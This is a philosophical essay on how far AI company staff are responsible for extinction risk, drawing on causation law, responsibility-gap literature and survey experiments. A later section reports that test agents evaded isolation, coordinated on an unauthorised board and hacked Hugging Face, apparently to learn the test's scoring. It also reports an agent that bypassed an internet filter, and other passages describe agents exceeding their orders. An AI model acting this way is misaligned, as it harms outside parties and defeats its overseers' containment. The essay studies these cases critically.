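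Carlsmith accepts much of the case for joint refusal. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the risk of building it with present knowledge. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway, and he notes that people who simply want to be part of the action can easily abuse this argument. He supports global restrictions that would stop everyone, but he denies that Anthropic must therefore shut down alone. Some companies that are in the race or might join it profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. If so, their decisions don't depend on reasoning like his, and he can't influence them by choosing as though he were choosing for everybody.

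This is a good reason to doubt that joint refusal would eliminate the risk, but refusing could still be worthwhile. In Ana's example, if A and B stopped and C went ahead, the risk would fall from 27.1% to 10%, because each company adds a separate danger.

The result can be reversed if only the first system matters. Suppose the three companies are equally likely to finish first, and the risk is 15% if A or B wins and 30% if C does. The average risk is 20% if all three compete. It rises to 30% if A and B drop out, unless the slower pace gives C time to make its system safer. So Carlsmith's reply works best for a company that is more careful than the holdouts, in a race where finishing first prevents later systems from doing harm. A company has to show that both conditions hold before it can justify its own work by pointing to C's refusal to stop.

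### How to find out

AI companies already have some of the evidence about employees, including how long vacancies last, who fills them and where those people worked before. Unexpected absences, such as when an engineer falls ill or can't get a visa, would be the most useful to study because companies prepare for planned departures. If teams missing an engineer progressed as fast as similar teams that weren't, engineers like Ana would have good reason to think they're replaceable.

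Outsiders could learn whether companies are replaceable only if one of them stopped for much longer than two weeks. They could then see whether its rivals cut their testing time or started larger training runs, and whether its customers and best researchers moved to those rivals. Even this would be unlikely to give a precise value for n, the chance that nobody builds the AI, because n also depends on what governments do.

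Companies could find out which of them would join a refusal without having to stop first. Each could sign a commitment to stop that takes effect only when named rivals have also signed and inspectors can check that everyone complies. A company that continues only because its rivals do would give up very little by signing. If companies A and B signed and C did not, people would know that C intended to go ahead regardless.

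## Whether the AI's own actions break the chain of responsibility

Even if Ana accepts that someone else's willingness to do her job wouldn't excuse her, she might argue that responsibility passes to whoever acts last. Her managers decide whether to release the system, and the system then does the killing. On this view, her responsibility ended when she handed over her code.

### When another person's choice intervenes

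Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes between someone's conduct and a harm. Hart and Honoré developed the best-known version of the rule in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*, a short introduction for students, gives the condition as a "free, voluntary and informed act" by a third party. Such an act cuts off the responsibility of people who acted earlier, even if the harm would not have happened without them. Three English cases show how the condition works:

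- In 2007, the House of Lords considered a dealer who had filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to a man, who injected himself and died. The judges quashed the dealer's conviction for manslaughter because the man had freely chosen to inject a drug he knew about.
- In 1983, the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter conviction of a man who had used a girl as a shield while he fired at the police. A police bullet killed her, but the officers were defending themselves, so their shots didn't count as a free choice.
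- In 1840, a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and her five-year-old son gave it to the baby. The mother was still guilty of murder, since neither the nurse nor the boy knew what it was.

A free and informed act doesn't always cut off earlier responsibility. One exception is when the first person should have expected the act. In a 1935 case, a driver left two horses unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone at them, and they bolted and injured a policeman who tried to stop them. The driver's employer had to pay damages because a boy throwing a stone was the kind of thing that might happen there.

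Another exception covers people who had a duty to guard against the act. In a 1948 case, a decorator went out for wallpaper and left his client's front door unlocked, and a thief stole her jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the decorator had to pay because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

Ana's managers probably don't break the chain. They would know about the danger but not that this particular system was lethal, so they wouldn't be choosing the deaths as the man chose to inject the heroin. Their decision would also be predictable, and Joel Feinberg argued, against Hart and Honoré, that the more predictable a person's conduct is, the less reason there is to treat it as breaking the chain, even when it is free.

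The rule might help Ana more if the wrong is the 10% gamble itself, because her managers choose that freely and know what they are risking. She could still be an accomplice, though. Someone who sells a gun to a man who has announced that he will murder his wife may well be guilty of helping, even though the seller isn't the killer. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that UK prosecutors can charge such a helper as though he had committed the crime himself, whether or not a court convicts the killer.

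### Whether an AI can be a free agent

An AI that kills everyone might seem more likely than the managers to break the chain of responsibility. It could plan the killing for months and know exactly what would follow, so it would act deliberately and with full information. It is harder to say whether it would act freely, because its aims would come from the training A gave it, even if A had wanted it to have different ones.

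Courts wouldn't currently treat an AI's actions as breaking the chain of responsibility. Krook notes that lawyers treat AI as software or property, with no legal personhood and no capacity for a guilty mind. Its position is therefore like that of a five-year-old boy or an escaped tiger. If a tiger mauls someone, its keeper has to pay damages, even though the tiger chose to attack.

The legal status of AI could change, and moral philosophers needn't follow the courts. But even if A's system were as free as any human being, both exceptions would still apply. A's engineers have read warnings that such a system might kill everyone, so the killing is about as foreseeable as an unprecedented event can be. A also has a duty to guard against it, so the company is like a decorator who left the door unlocked after hearing about a thief in the street.

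Courts often don't require that anyone could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In a 1963 case, Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could have expected a child to get burned, even though nobody could have expected the explosion. By the same reasoning, Ana couldn't defend herself by saying that the system had used a virus when everybody was worried about missiles.

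Legal scholars disagree about how well existing rules would handle harm caused by AI. Pinchas Huberman warns that when a learning machine causes harm, it may be impossible to trace that harm to anything its designer, manufacturer or user did wrong. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that calling AI autonomous and unpredictable misleads people about the law, because the harm still comes about through human conduct. Kim thinks the main difficulty is that many people's conduct contributes to a single harm. Kim's account seems closer to Ana's situation, since she has 999 colleagues.

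### An AI that disobeys and an AI that obeys

Ana would have a better defence if a person had used the AI to kill everyone than if the AI had acted alone, though people who say "The AI did it" assume the opposite. Suppose a member of a doomsday cult asks A's system to design a virus that will kill everyone, and it does. The cultist acts freely, knows what will happen and wants it to happen. If anyone's act can cut off the responsibility of A's engineers, the cultist's can. If the system instead kills everyone in pursuit of some aim of its own, no human chose the deaths.

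Her defence would have limits even in the cultist's case. AI companies train their systems to refuse such requests because they expect some people to make them. A company that released a system without these refusals would again be like the decorator.

Criminal law has more trouble with an AI that exceeds its orders. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user gives an AI agent a lawful task and the agent commits a crime to complete it. The user had no criminal intent, and legally the agent can't have any. The people who physically carry out the crime may be innocent too. Krook describes a website, RentAHuman, on which AI agents can already hire people for errands. Somebody who delivers a package for an agent may know as little about its contents as the nurse knew about the poison. An AI with the goal of killing everyone could use many such helpers, who would help cause extinction without being to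 blame for it.

Krook proposes changing the law so that prosecutors don't have to prove intent in some of these cases. Users and hired helpers would be liable for commonly known risks, and developers for harm to the public and risks to whole systems. This would let courts punish someone, but it wouldn't settle who deserves punishment.

### The responsibility gap

If nobody could control the system and the system can't be blamed, perhaps nobody is responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave this problem its name. It starts from the principle that it's fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, somebody nearly always has control. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as the manual describes,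 and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and adjusts its behaviour to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The programmer never wrote the rule the lift was following, because the lift learned it in use. Nobody could have found the rule by inspecting the lift's neural network, which stores what it learns as numerical weights that people can't read directly. And the lift was bound to make some mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control to be responsible for this mistake.

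Matthias adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he calls that a different point. It is the main point for Ana, because she can decide whether to help build the system even if she may have no control over what it does once it is finished. Matthias also thought that society couldn't realistically give up learning machines, since no simpler program could run sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. That may be true of lifts, but society has always managed without superintelligence.

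The philosopher Robert Sparrow used the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. In an example from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its equipment worked perfectly, and it had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers whom a court could try for this war crime:

- **The programmers:** They may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. More importantly, an autonomous machine can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
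- **The commanding officer:** An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer would be answering for decisions he didn't control.
- **The machine:** Holding it responsible would require people to be able to punish it. Sparrow thinks nothing counts as punishment unless it causes suffering that could move people to sympathy, or to remorse if the machine turned out to be innocent.

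He compares the aircraft to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to send such machines into battle at all, because he thinks people fighting a just war must ensure that somebody can answer for the deaths they cause. He doesn't conclude that everyone involved is innocent. If Ana used the gap to excuse her work on A's system, she would be leaving out his objection to using the machines.

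His premise that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does also seems too strong. A contract killer acts autonomously, and the person who hired him is also responsible for the murder. The comparison with parents depends on what the parents knew. If a couple had a child after being told that any child of theirs had a 10% chance of killing everyone, few people would excuse them because the child had left home.

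### Choosing to start the machine

Another reply to Matthias and Sparrow focuses on the decision to start the machine. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car without stopping. Calderonio grants that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible if the new design turns out to be dangerous, since he didn't foresee it, but he did choose to start the factory.

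Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's officer. The officer knew that the weapon would make its own decisions, so he could foresee that it might make bad ones. He chose to activate it when he could have left it switched off, and Calderonio thinks that gave him enough control to be open to blame.

People reason the same way about drunk drivers. A man may be too drunk to control his car when he hits someone, but he was in control earlier, when he decided to drink before driving home.

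Calderonio also argues that an AI isn't an agent, because it can't act until a human starts it. This is less convincing, since a company can leave a system running indefinitely and one AI can start another. The reply doesn't depend on this argument, though, because starting something you know you can't control is a choice whether or not it is an agent.

The reply works best against the person who takes the final step. At A, that would be the executive who approves the release, or whoever starts the training run if the system could escape before release. The choice Ana herself controlled was to take the job. By taking it, she knowingly chose to help A reach the point at which an executive could take that final step.

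In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to be responsible for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. If A's chief executive had to sign such an agreement before every release, he might be more careful. But nobody could hold him to it after an extinction, and his signature couldn't remove any blame that his staff already deserved.

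### Outcomes that nobody could prevent alone

Groups can produce responsibility gaps without AI. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) test for responsibility by asking whether one person could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. Under this same test, neither the clemency board nor the governor was responsible for the innocent prisoner's death. Naumov and Tao apply it to the launch procedure for American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president must authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer can't turn both.

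If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. But suppose an enemy has attacked with nuclear weapons, the president should order a retaliatory strike, and he doesn't. He couldn't have guaranteed a strike, because either officer might have refused to turn a key. If he gives the order and one officer refuses, that officer couldn't have guaranteed a strike either, because the other might also have refused. So on this definition, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate.

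The gap would be smaller if the officers acted in turn. Suppose the second officer could see whether the first had turned her key. If she had, he could guarantee a launch by turning his, and he would be responsible if he didn't. But if she refused, nobody would be responsible, because she couldn't have been sure he would follow her.

Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a decision procedure has no gaps in responsibility only if, in every possible course of events, there is some point at which one person can settle the matter either way. They call this an elected dictatorship. One of their examples is a dean who can make an unpopular decision himself or pass it to a committee of three. No member can guarantee the result of the committee's vote, but the dean could have decided himself, so he is responsible for whatever the committee does. A chief executive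 who handed the decision about a release to a safety board would be in the same position.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) discuss an example much like that of the three AI developers. Three factories each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms would kill all the fish in a river. Suppose A, B and C each have a system that is certain to kill everyone if released. If they all decide at the same time, none of them can guarantee that humanity survives, because the others might release theirs. So none is responsible for the extinction, even if all three release their systems.

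Now suppose the companies decide in the order A, B, C, and each knows what the earlier ones did. If A and B hold back and C releases its system, C is responsible, because it could have guaranteed humanity's survival. Otherwise there is still a gap, which Jiang and Naumov fill with "higher-order" responsibility. A company has second-order responsibility if it could have made sure that somebody was responsible for any extinction, and third-order responsibility if it could have made sure that there was no gap in second-order responsibility.

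| Who releases a lethal system | Who could have guaranteed survival | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Only C | C | C, in the ordinary sense |
| B, after A holds back | Nobody | B, at the second order |
| A | Nobody | A, at the third order |

They prove that if n participants decide in turn and the harm occurs, at least one of them is responsible at the nth order or below.

These results are useful for designing organisations. Give-way signs at junctions determine which driver must decide last, and therefore who is at fault in a crash. In an earlier example from Jiang and Naumov, a dance team of one woman and two men must include a man and a woman wearing the same colour. If the woman chooses her costume last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, either man can match her, and each can blame the other. A company that wanted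 one person to answer for each release could let that person decide last, after seeing all the test results, with the power to cancel the release.

The definition is too lenient as an account of blame, which the prisoner's case already suggested. If A released a system that killed everyone, A would have no ordinary responsibility for the extinction, because B might have caused one later. Ana is even easier to excuse under the definition, because A might have released the system without her. The definition is still useful for identifying who could have stopped a disaster on their own.

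### What ordinary people think

Judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so ordinary people's views of these cases matter. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with about 690 people in the UK and the US. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI were involved in hacking bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

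In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had told an AI to make money and the AI had decided by itself to hack the accounts. On average, they gave the AI 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, and the user 42 and 45. The second experiment, with 159 people, varied how much the AI decided:

| Who decided what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
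| User chose both the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants mainly blamed the user for misuse, and the AI when it went beyond its instructions. But once the AI had chosen the means, also choosing the goal did not significantly change its causal rating. In the last version, the AI hacked the accounts to gain more influence over society, and participants rated its causal role much as they had when it was only trying to make money for the user.

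Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated the human's causal role at 92 and the AI's at less than 30. The gap was much wider than when the AI did the hacking, perhaps because people think a human is freer than an AI to ignore a suggestion.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to AI companies because it added the developer. In one version, a user ordered the hacking. The developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but it released the AI anyway to beat its competitors. Participants saw the developer and the user as causes to a similar degree. In the other version, the user only asked for money, and the developer had never run the tests. Participants rated the developer as a cause about as highly as the AI. They didn't treat the AI's own decision as breaking the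 causal chain back to the developer.

The fifth experiment gives a reason to be careful with these ratings. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, this description lowered the user's rating as a cause from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing. Participants rated everyone on separate scales, so rating one higher didn't require rating another lower. If just describing the machine in more detail makes a person seem less responsible, a defence lawyer could help A's engineers considerably by listing all the parts of its system.

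All five experiments used the same story about stolen money, and Carro and Lagnado caution that the results may not apply elsewhere. The developer was always a company, so nobody rated an individual engineer. The findings may help to predict how a jury would react to A, but the jury could still be wrong. The people who gave the AI 74 out of 100 for blame may never have considered Sparrow's question of whether a machine can deserve blame.

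### The attack on Hugging Face

These questions arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test was scored.

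Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

So far, the consequences have fallen on OpenAI as a company. It paused some training, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would change its safety rules. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is also investigating several AI companies, but that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). No engineer or executive appears to have been charged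 or publicly blamed by name.

There are good grounds for investigating OpenAI first, although an investigation isn't a finding of fault. OpenAI chose to run the test and was responsible for keeping the agents contained. Agents are isolated in such tests largely because one that is trying to hack things might well attack something outside the test. So OpenAI would still have been like the decorator who left the door unlocked, even if the agents had been free in every sense that Hart and Honoré required.

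A case against an individual would be harder to make. The main American law against hacking generally requires a person to have intentionally accessed a computer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this break-in, so it resembles Krook's example of an agent that exceeds its orders. An engineer who built one part of the test may not have been able to cancel it or predict what 1,200 agents would do together. There would be a stronger case against a manager who could have cancelled the test, particularly if she had reason to think that the isolation might fail.

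OpenAI had another incident on 20 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. This did far less damage than the July attack, but OpenAI could less easily excuse it as a surprise because it already knew that its agents could get out.

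## How role, knowledge and influence change the answer

A manager who could have cancelled OpenAI's hacking test is easier to blame for the attack on Hugging Face than an engineer who built one part of the test. Ana's example has left out such differences so far by giving each of A's 1,000 staff an equal share of the company's 10% risk.

### Four people at company A

Suppose A employs a chief executive, a capabilities researcher (who makes its models more powerful), a safety researcher and an office manager. The capabilities researcher raises A's risk by 0.1 percentage points, ten times as much as Ana would. The safety researcher lowers it by 0.05 points, and the office manager raises it by 0.001 points. None of these three would be replaced if they left. The chief executive could cancel the project, but there is a 50% chance that the board would overrule him. These numbers are invented,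 like the rest of the example. As before, changes in A's risk matter only in the 81% of cases in which B and C both avoid building a lethal system.

| Person | Effect on the total risk, per million | What the person can foresee | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | +40,500 if he lets the project continue | Sees all the test results and warnings | The project, if the board agrees |
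| Capabilities researcher | +810 | Sees how fast the models are improving | Her own work, and perhaps a training run that depends on it |
| Safety researcher | −405 | Knows how A's precautions might fail | Perhaps a release, if A needs her approval |
| Office manager | +8 | Has read the warnings in the news | Only his own work |

The chief executive's number measures a different decision from the others. If he had turned down the job, the board would probably have appointed someone with similar plans, so taking it may have made little difference. But once he has the job, he decides every day whether the project continues, and nobody is waiting to decide in his place. The argument that someone else would have done it might therefore justify taking the job, but not much of what he does in it.

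The four differ less clearly in knowledge than in influence. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views, so the office manager has probably heard that AI might kill everyone, but he has no way to check. The capabilities researcher can compare the warnings with what she sees the models do, while the office manager has to decide which experts to trust, much as he would if he worked somewhere else.

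### Whether sincere doubt is an excuse

Most philosophers accept that people are to blame for a harm only if they knew it might happen or should have known. In an essay of 1877, W.K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is seaworthy but talks himself out of his doubts, and he sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails. It sinks, and everyone on board drowns. Clifford thought the man was guilty of their deaths because he had no right to believe what he did on the evidence he had, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

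An engineer who avoids reading about AI risk because she likes her job is in the shipowner's position. An engineer who reads the arguments fairly and finds them unconvincing is harder to blame. The philosopher Gideon Rosen has argued that ignorance is culpable only if it results from something the person knew was wrong when she did it. By that standard, the second engineer is blameless even if she is mistaken.

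But her doubts would make the job safe by her own estimate only if she were extremely confident in them. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the warnings are right, and that A is harmless if they are wrong. If she takes Ana's job and nobody else would have filled it, she should expect to add 1% of 648,000 deaths, or 6,480. To expect less than one death, she would have to be more than 99.9998% sure that the warnings are wrong. Most people who call the danger science fiction probably aren't claiming to be that sure.

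(She might reply that anyone could make her feel guilty by inventing a disaster large enough. That is a good reason to ignore a stranger who says that her shoes will end the world. It is a weaker reason to ignore the people who run her company's safety research.)

Honest doubt can greatly reduce blame without showing that the work is acceptable. Someone who believes there is a 10% risk of extinction and joins anyway can't use this defence. In criminal law, a person is negligent if she fails to notice a risk she should have noticed, and reckless if she notices it and goes ahead without a good enough reason. The law usually treats recklessness as worse. If two capabilities researchers do identical work, the one who believes the warnings is therefore more to blame, unless she has a justification the other lacks.

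Believing that AI could cause extinction should not count against someone who uses that belief to warn people. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who defended judging AI work by its consequences, says in a video that the chance of extinction is at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. Nanda works on safety and has spoken about the danger, so it would be strange to think less of him than of a colleague who has never considered the question. The same belief would count against him if he worked on making models more powerful and told nobody about the risk.

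NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists the reasons insiders give for continuing to build AI despite the danger. Besides the race, they say that the benefits are worth the risk and that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10% to 25%, but also promises a world without poverty or disease. The benefits might justify the gamble to people who had agreed to take it. The need to study real systems justifies a safety researcher's work better than a capabilities researcher's, because it supports building each new model only when people understand the last one. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, told the same video project that the companies are instead racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

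A few people may know about the danger and not mind it. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior to us. This is one person's estimate, and the essay, which argues for reducing the influence of utilitarians at AI companies, concedes that the prominent staff it names may not hold any such view. Someone who wrongly believed that AI would not kill people might have made an honest mistake, but anyone comfortable with extinction could not plead ignorance. Few of the people killed would accept the belief that AI would be better than humans as an excuse.

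### Whether safety staff make things safer

The safety researcher's number in the table is negative only by assumption. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, doubts that real safety staff deserve a negative number. He complained to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, that it was recommending jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some in IT support and product development. It removed one of the jobs he had questioned, and nine months later he published his complaint.

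Ellen argues that engineers in other industries make a machine safe by first deciding what it is for, where people will use it and who will operate it. AI companies want to sell systems that anyone can use for anything, so their safety staff can only patch problems while the systems keep growing. He thinks this makes some of their jobs nearly ceremonial. A company can still point to its safety research when lawmakers propose stricter rules or when idealistic engineers decide where to work. He would rather the companies left the ceremonial posts empty and told the public that they were being reckless.

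One reader asked Ellen whether he would prefer AI companies to spend less on safety, or to hire people who worried less. The reader didn't think the safety jobs were obviously ceremonial, and argued that even a powerless safety researcher could do some good. She could keep track of what the company was doing and leave a written record of her concerns. Capabilities researchers might take the danger more seriously if they had lunch with her every day. And if the company behaved recklessly, she could expose it, which an outsider couldn't do. Ellen replied that everything depended on this last point. He saw some hope if staff would blow the whistle on bad engineering, but asked when they were going to start.

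Events in 2026 give each of them some support. When Hubinger and Marks confirmed much of what Coxon had said, people paid attention partly because both men still worked at Anthropic. But they gave opinions about the danger, whereas Ellen had asked for evidence of particular malpractice. Influence inside a company can also fade. The Standard reports that Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said it was becoming harder to shape the technology's direction before she left in 2024.

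Ellen's point about respectability can be put in numbers. A safety researcher at A lowers its risk by 0.05 points, and a capabilities researcher raises it by 0.1. The safety researcher therefore does more harm than good if there is more than a 50% chance that her good reputation attracts one capabilities researcher to A who would otherwise have left the field. That chance is probably far lower for a junior employee than for a famous one.

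Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work could be harmful even if it succeeds. They call the problem a climb to Armageddon. A rock climber is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You are certain that she will fall sooner or later. The chalk would help her to get higher first, so if you give it to her, she may die instead of breaking a few bones. The argument about AI has the same form:

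1. AI will have a serious safety failure at some point, meaning one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss an argument that nobody should do safety work. They know this sounds implausible, so they present it as a puzzle, but they think it is surprisingly hard to refute.

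Optimists reject line 1, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people at every stage, and that destruction doesn't require the precision that perfect safety does. Even if AI helped with safety, and its power to protect kept pace on average with its power to harm, one bad period could be enough for a disaster. Others reject line 2, because safeguards could limit the harm when a more powerful AI fails. The reply is that widespread damage is usually harder to undo than to prevent, and that deaths can't be undone at all.

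There is more to say for a third reply, that we should consider what happens after the first fall. The climber with a broken ankle goes home, but AI companies might start climbing again the next morning. Let r be the chance that a small early disaster would persuade people to stop for good, and let q be the chance that safety work prevents extinction. Suppose that the early disaster would kill a million people, and that everyone dies later if neither of these things happens. The expected deaths are

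r × 1 million + (1 − r) × 8 billion without safety work, and

(1 − q) × 8 billion with it.

A million is so much smaller than 8 billion that safety work saves lives whenever q is at least as large as r. The climbing example assumes that q is zero and makes it easy to imagine that r is one. The attack on Hugging Face was far too small to count as a failure in line 1, but it shows how companies react to a warning. They paused some of their work for a few weeks and then resumed it. A disaster that killed a million people would surely frighten them more, but nobody knows whether it would stop them.

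Cappelen and colleagues respond that if it's wrong to hand over the chalk on one climb, it's wrong on every later climb. Their response doesn't help if safety work might prevent the fatal fall and small falls don't make anybody stop.

The argument gives safety researchers a useful way to examine their own jobs, by asking whether their work can stop a developer or mainly helps it build more powerful AI. Tests can stop a developer if they can block a release. Training that makes a model just obedient enough to sell mainly helps the developer continue, since it can use the income to build a more powerful model.

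### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, although he accepted much of the case against it. He had spent almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, largely studying the risks of AI. In explaining his move, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thought Anthropic might well play an important part in this, and that "everyone who chooses to work there should face this fact directly". He also thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that nobody had an adequate plan for avoiding it. The best available plan, in his view, was either to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem for us.

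He joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. The company wanted him to work on the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave, which suited a philosopher who had written about AI for years. He also expected to learn a lot from seeing how a company builds these systems. He believes AI companies can do some useful things more easily than outsiders, such as demonstrating dangerous behaviour in their own models and setting good standards for the industry. But he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do them when they would cost it a lot of money.

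Carlsmith's decision to work at Anthropic doesn't rest on his view that it does more good than harm, because one person's work can be good even if the company is harmful overall. In the table, for example, company A adds 81,000 in a million to the risk of extinction, while its safety researcher subtracts 405 in a million. Carlsmith notes that joining such a company might still be wrong even if the results were good. But some people he knows, including Hubinger, seem to him right to do this work, so he concludes that the harm a company does can't by itself make working there wrong.

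The distinction is sound, but this support for it is weak, because a critic would expect friendship to distort Carlsmith's judgement of his friends. The distinction also helps only those whose own work lowers the risk, and he admits that his might not lower it by much. He thinks most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those systems.

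One critic complained that Carlsmith had overlooked an obvious alternative, working against the companies. Carlsmith writes and speaks well, and the critic thought he could achieve more by campaigning for an international treaty. This is a fair objection because a consequentialist should compare a job with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. If Carlsmith would have lowered the risk of extinction by 405 in a million at Anthropic and by 1,000 in a million outside it, joining would have left the risk 595 in a million higher than staying out. He said that he might do more valuable work elsewhere, and that this was the most likely reason he would leave, but he chose not to explain his thinking about the alternatives.

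Another critic worried that many safety researchers were persuading themselves with the same arguments, which is hard for a researcher to detect in their own thinking. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by publishing his views before he started at Anthropic and planning to stay in touch with people who disagreed. He and Anthropic also agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, as long as he made clear that his other writing expressed only his own views.

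The sharpest criticism concerned the company shares Carlsmith would receive as part of his pay. One reader thought anyone who might have to call a system unsafe should first make sure that saying so wouldn't cost them a fortune. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would largely remove it. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also wanted security, freedom in his later career and money to help his family. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and keep thinking about giving them up.

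An Anthropic employee wrote that they never noticed their shares affecting their judgement when they argued for things that would cost the company money. Somebody replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, which is surely right. The employee thought friends, status and a stable job were much stronger influences, and another participant took this as a reason to guard against those influences as well as to refuse the shares. Promising the money to charity, as one employee had done with half of theirs, doesn't remove the conflict, because a person can badly want a charity to get $10 million instead of nothing.

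A safety researcher's shares in her company matter most when she has to recommend stopping, because on an ordinary day they don't change how her work affects the risk. If most of her value to humanity lies in her willingness to do that, and the shares make her half as likely to do it, humanity loses nearly half of her potential contribution. The case for refusing equity is therefore especially strong for people who judge whether a system is safe, and stronger still for the chief executive, who can act on their judgement.

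Carlsmith accepts that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Readers asked him what would have to happen first. Without an answer, an employee can keep accepting more danger as it grows. A researcher who resigned from OpenAI's alignment team in 2024 recommends that people who join a race have a way out from the start. Before her first day, an engineer like Ana could write down what would make her quit and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

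### Objecting from inside

Objecting sometimes changes a company's policy. According to the same former OpenAI researcher, an early draft of the company's safety policy left open whether OpenAI would release systems in the most dangerous category, "Critical". He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems in the top two categories unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. But the chief executive still made the final decision, and many or all of the people who had spoken up later left, though the rule may have depended on them.

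Companies can also discourage employees from objecting. OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and withdrew the threat only after it became public. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former staff said in a letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. Staying quiet leaves others unwarned whatever the reason, but an employee who does so because she might lose her savings is less to blame than one who just wants to avoid trouble.

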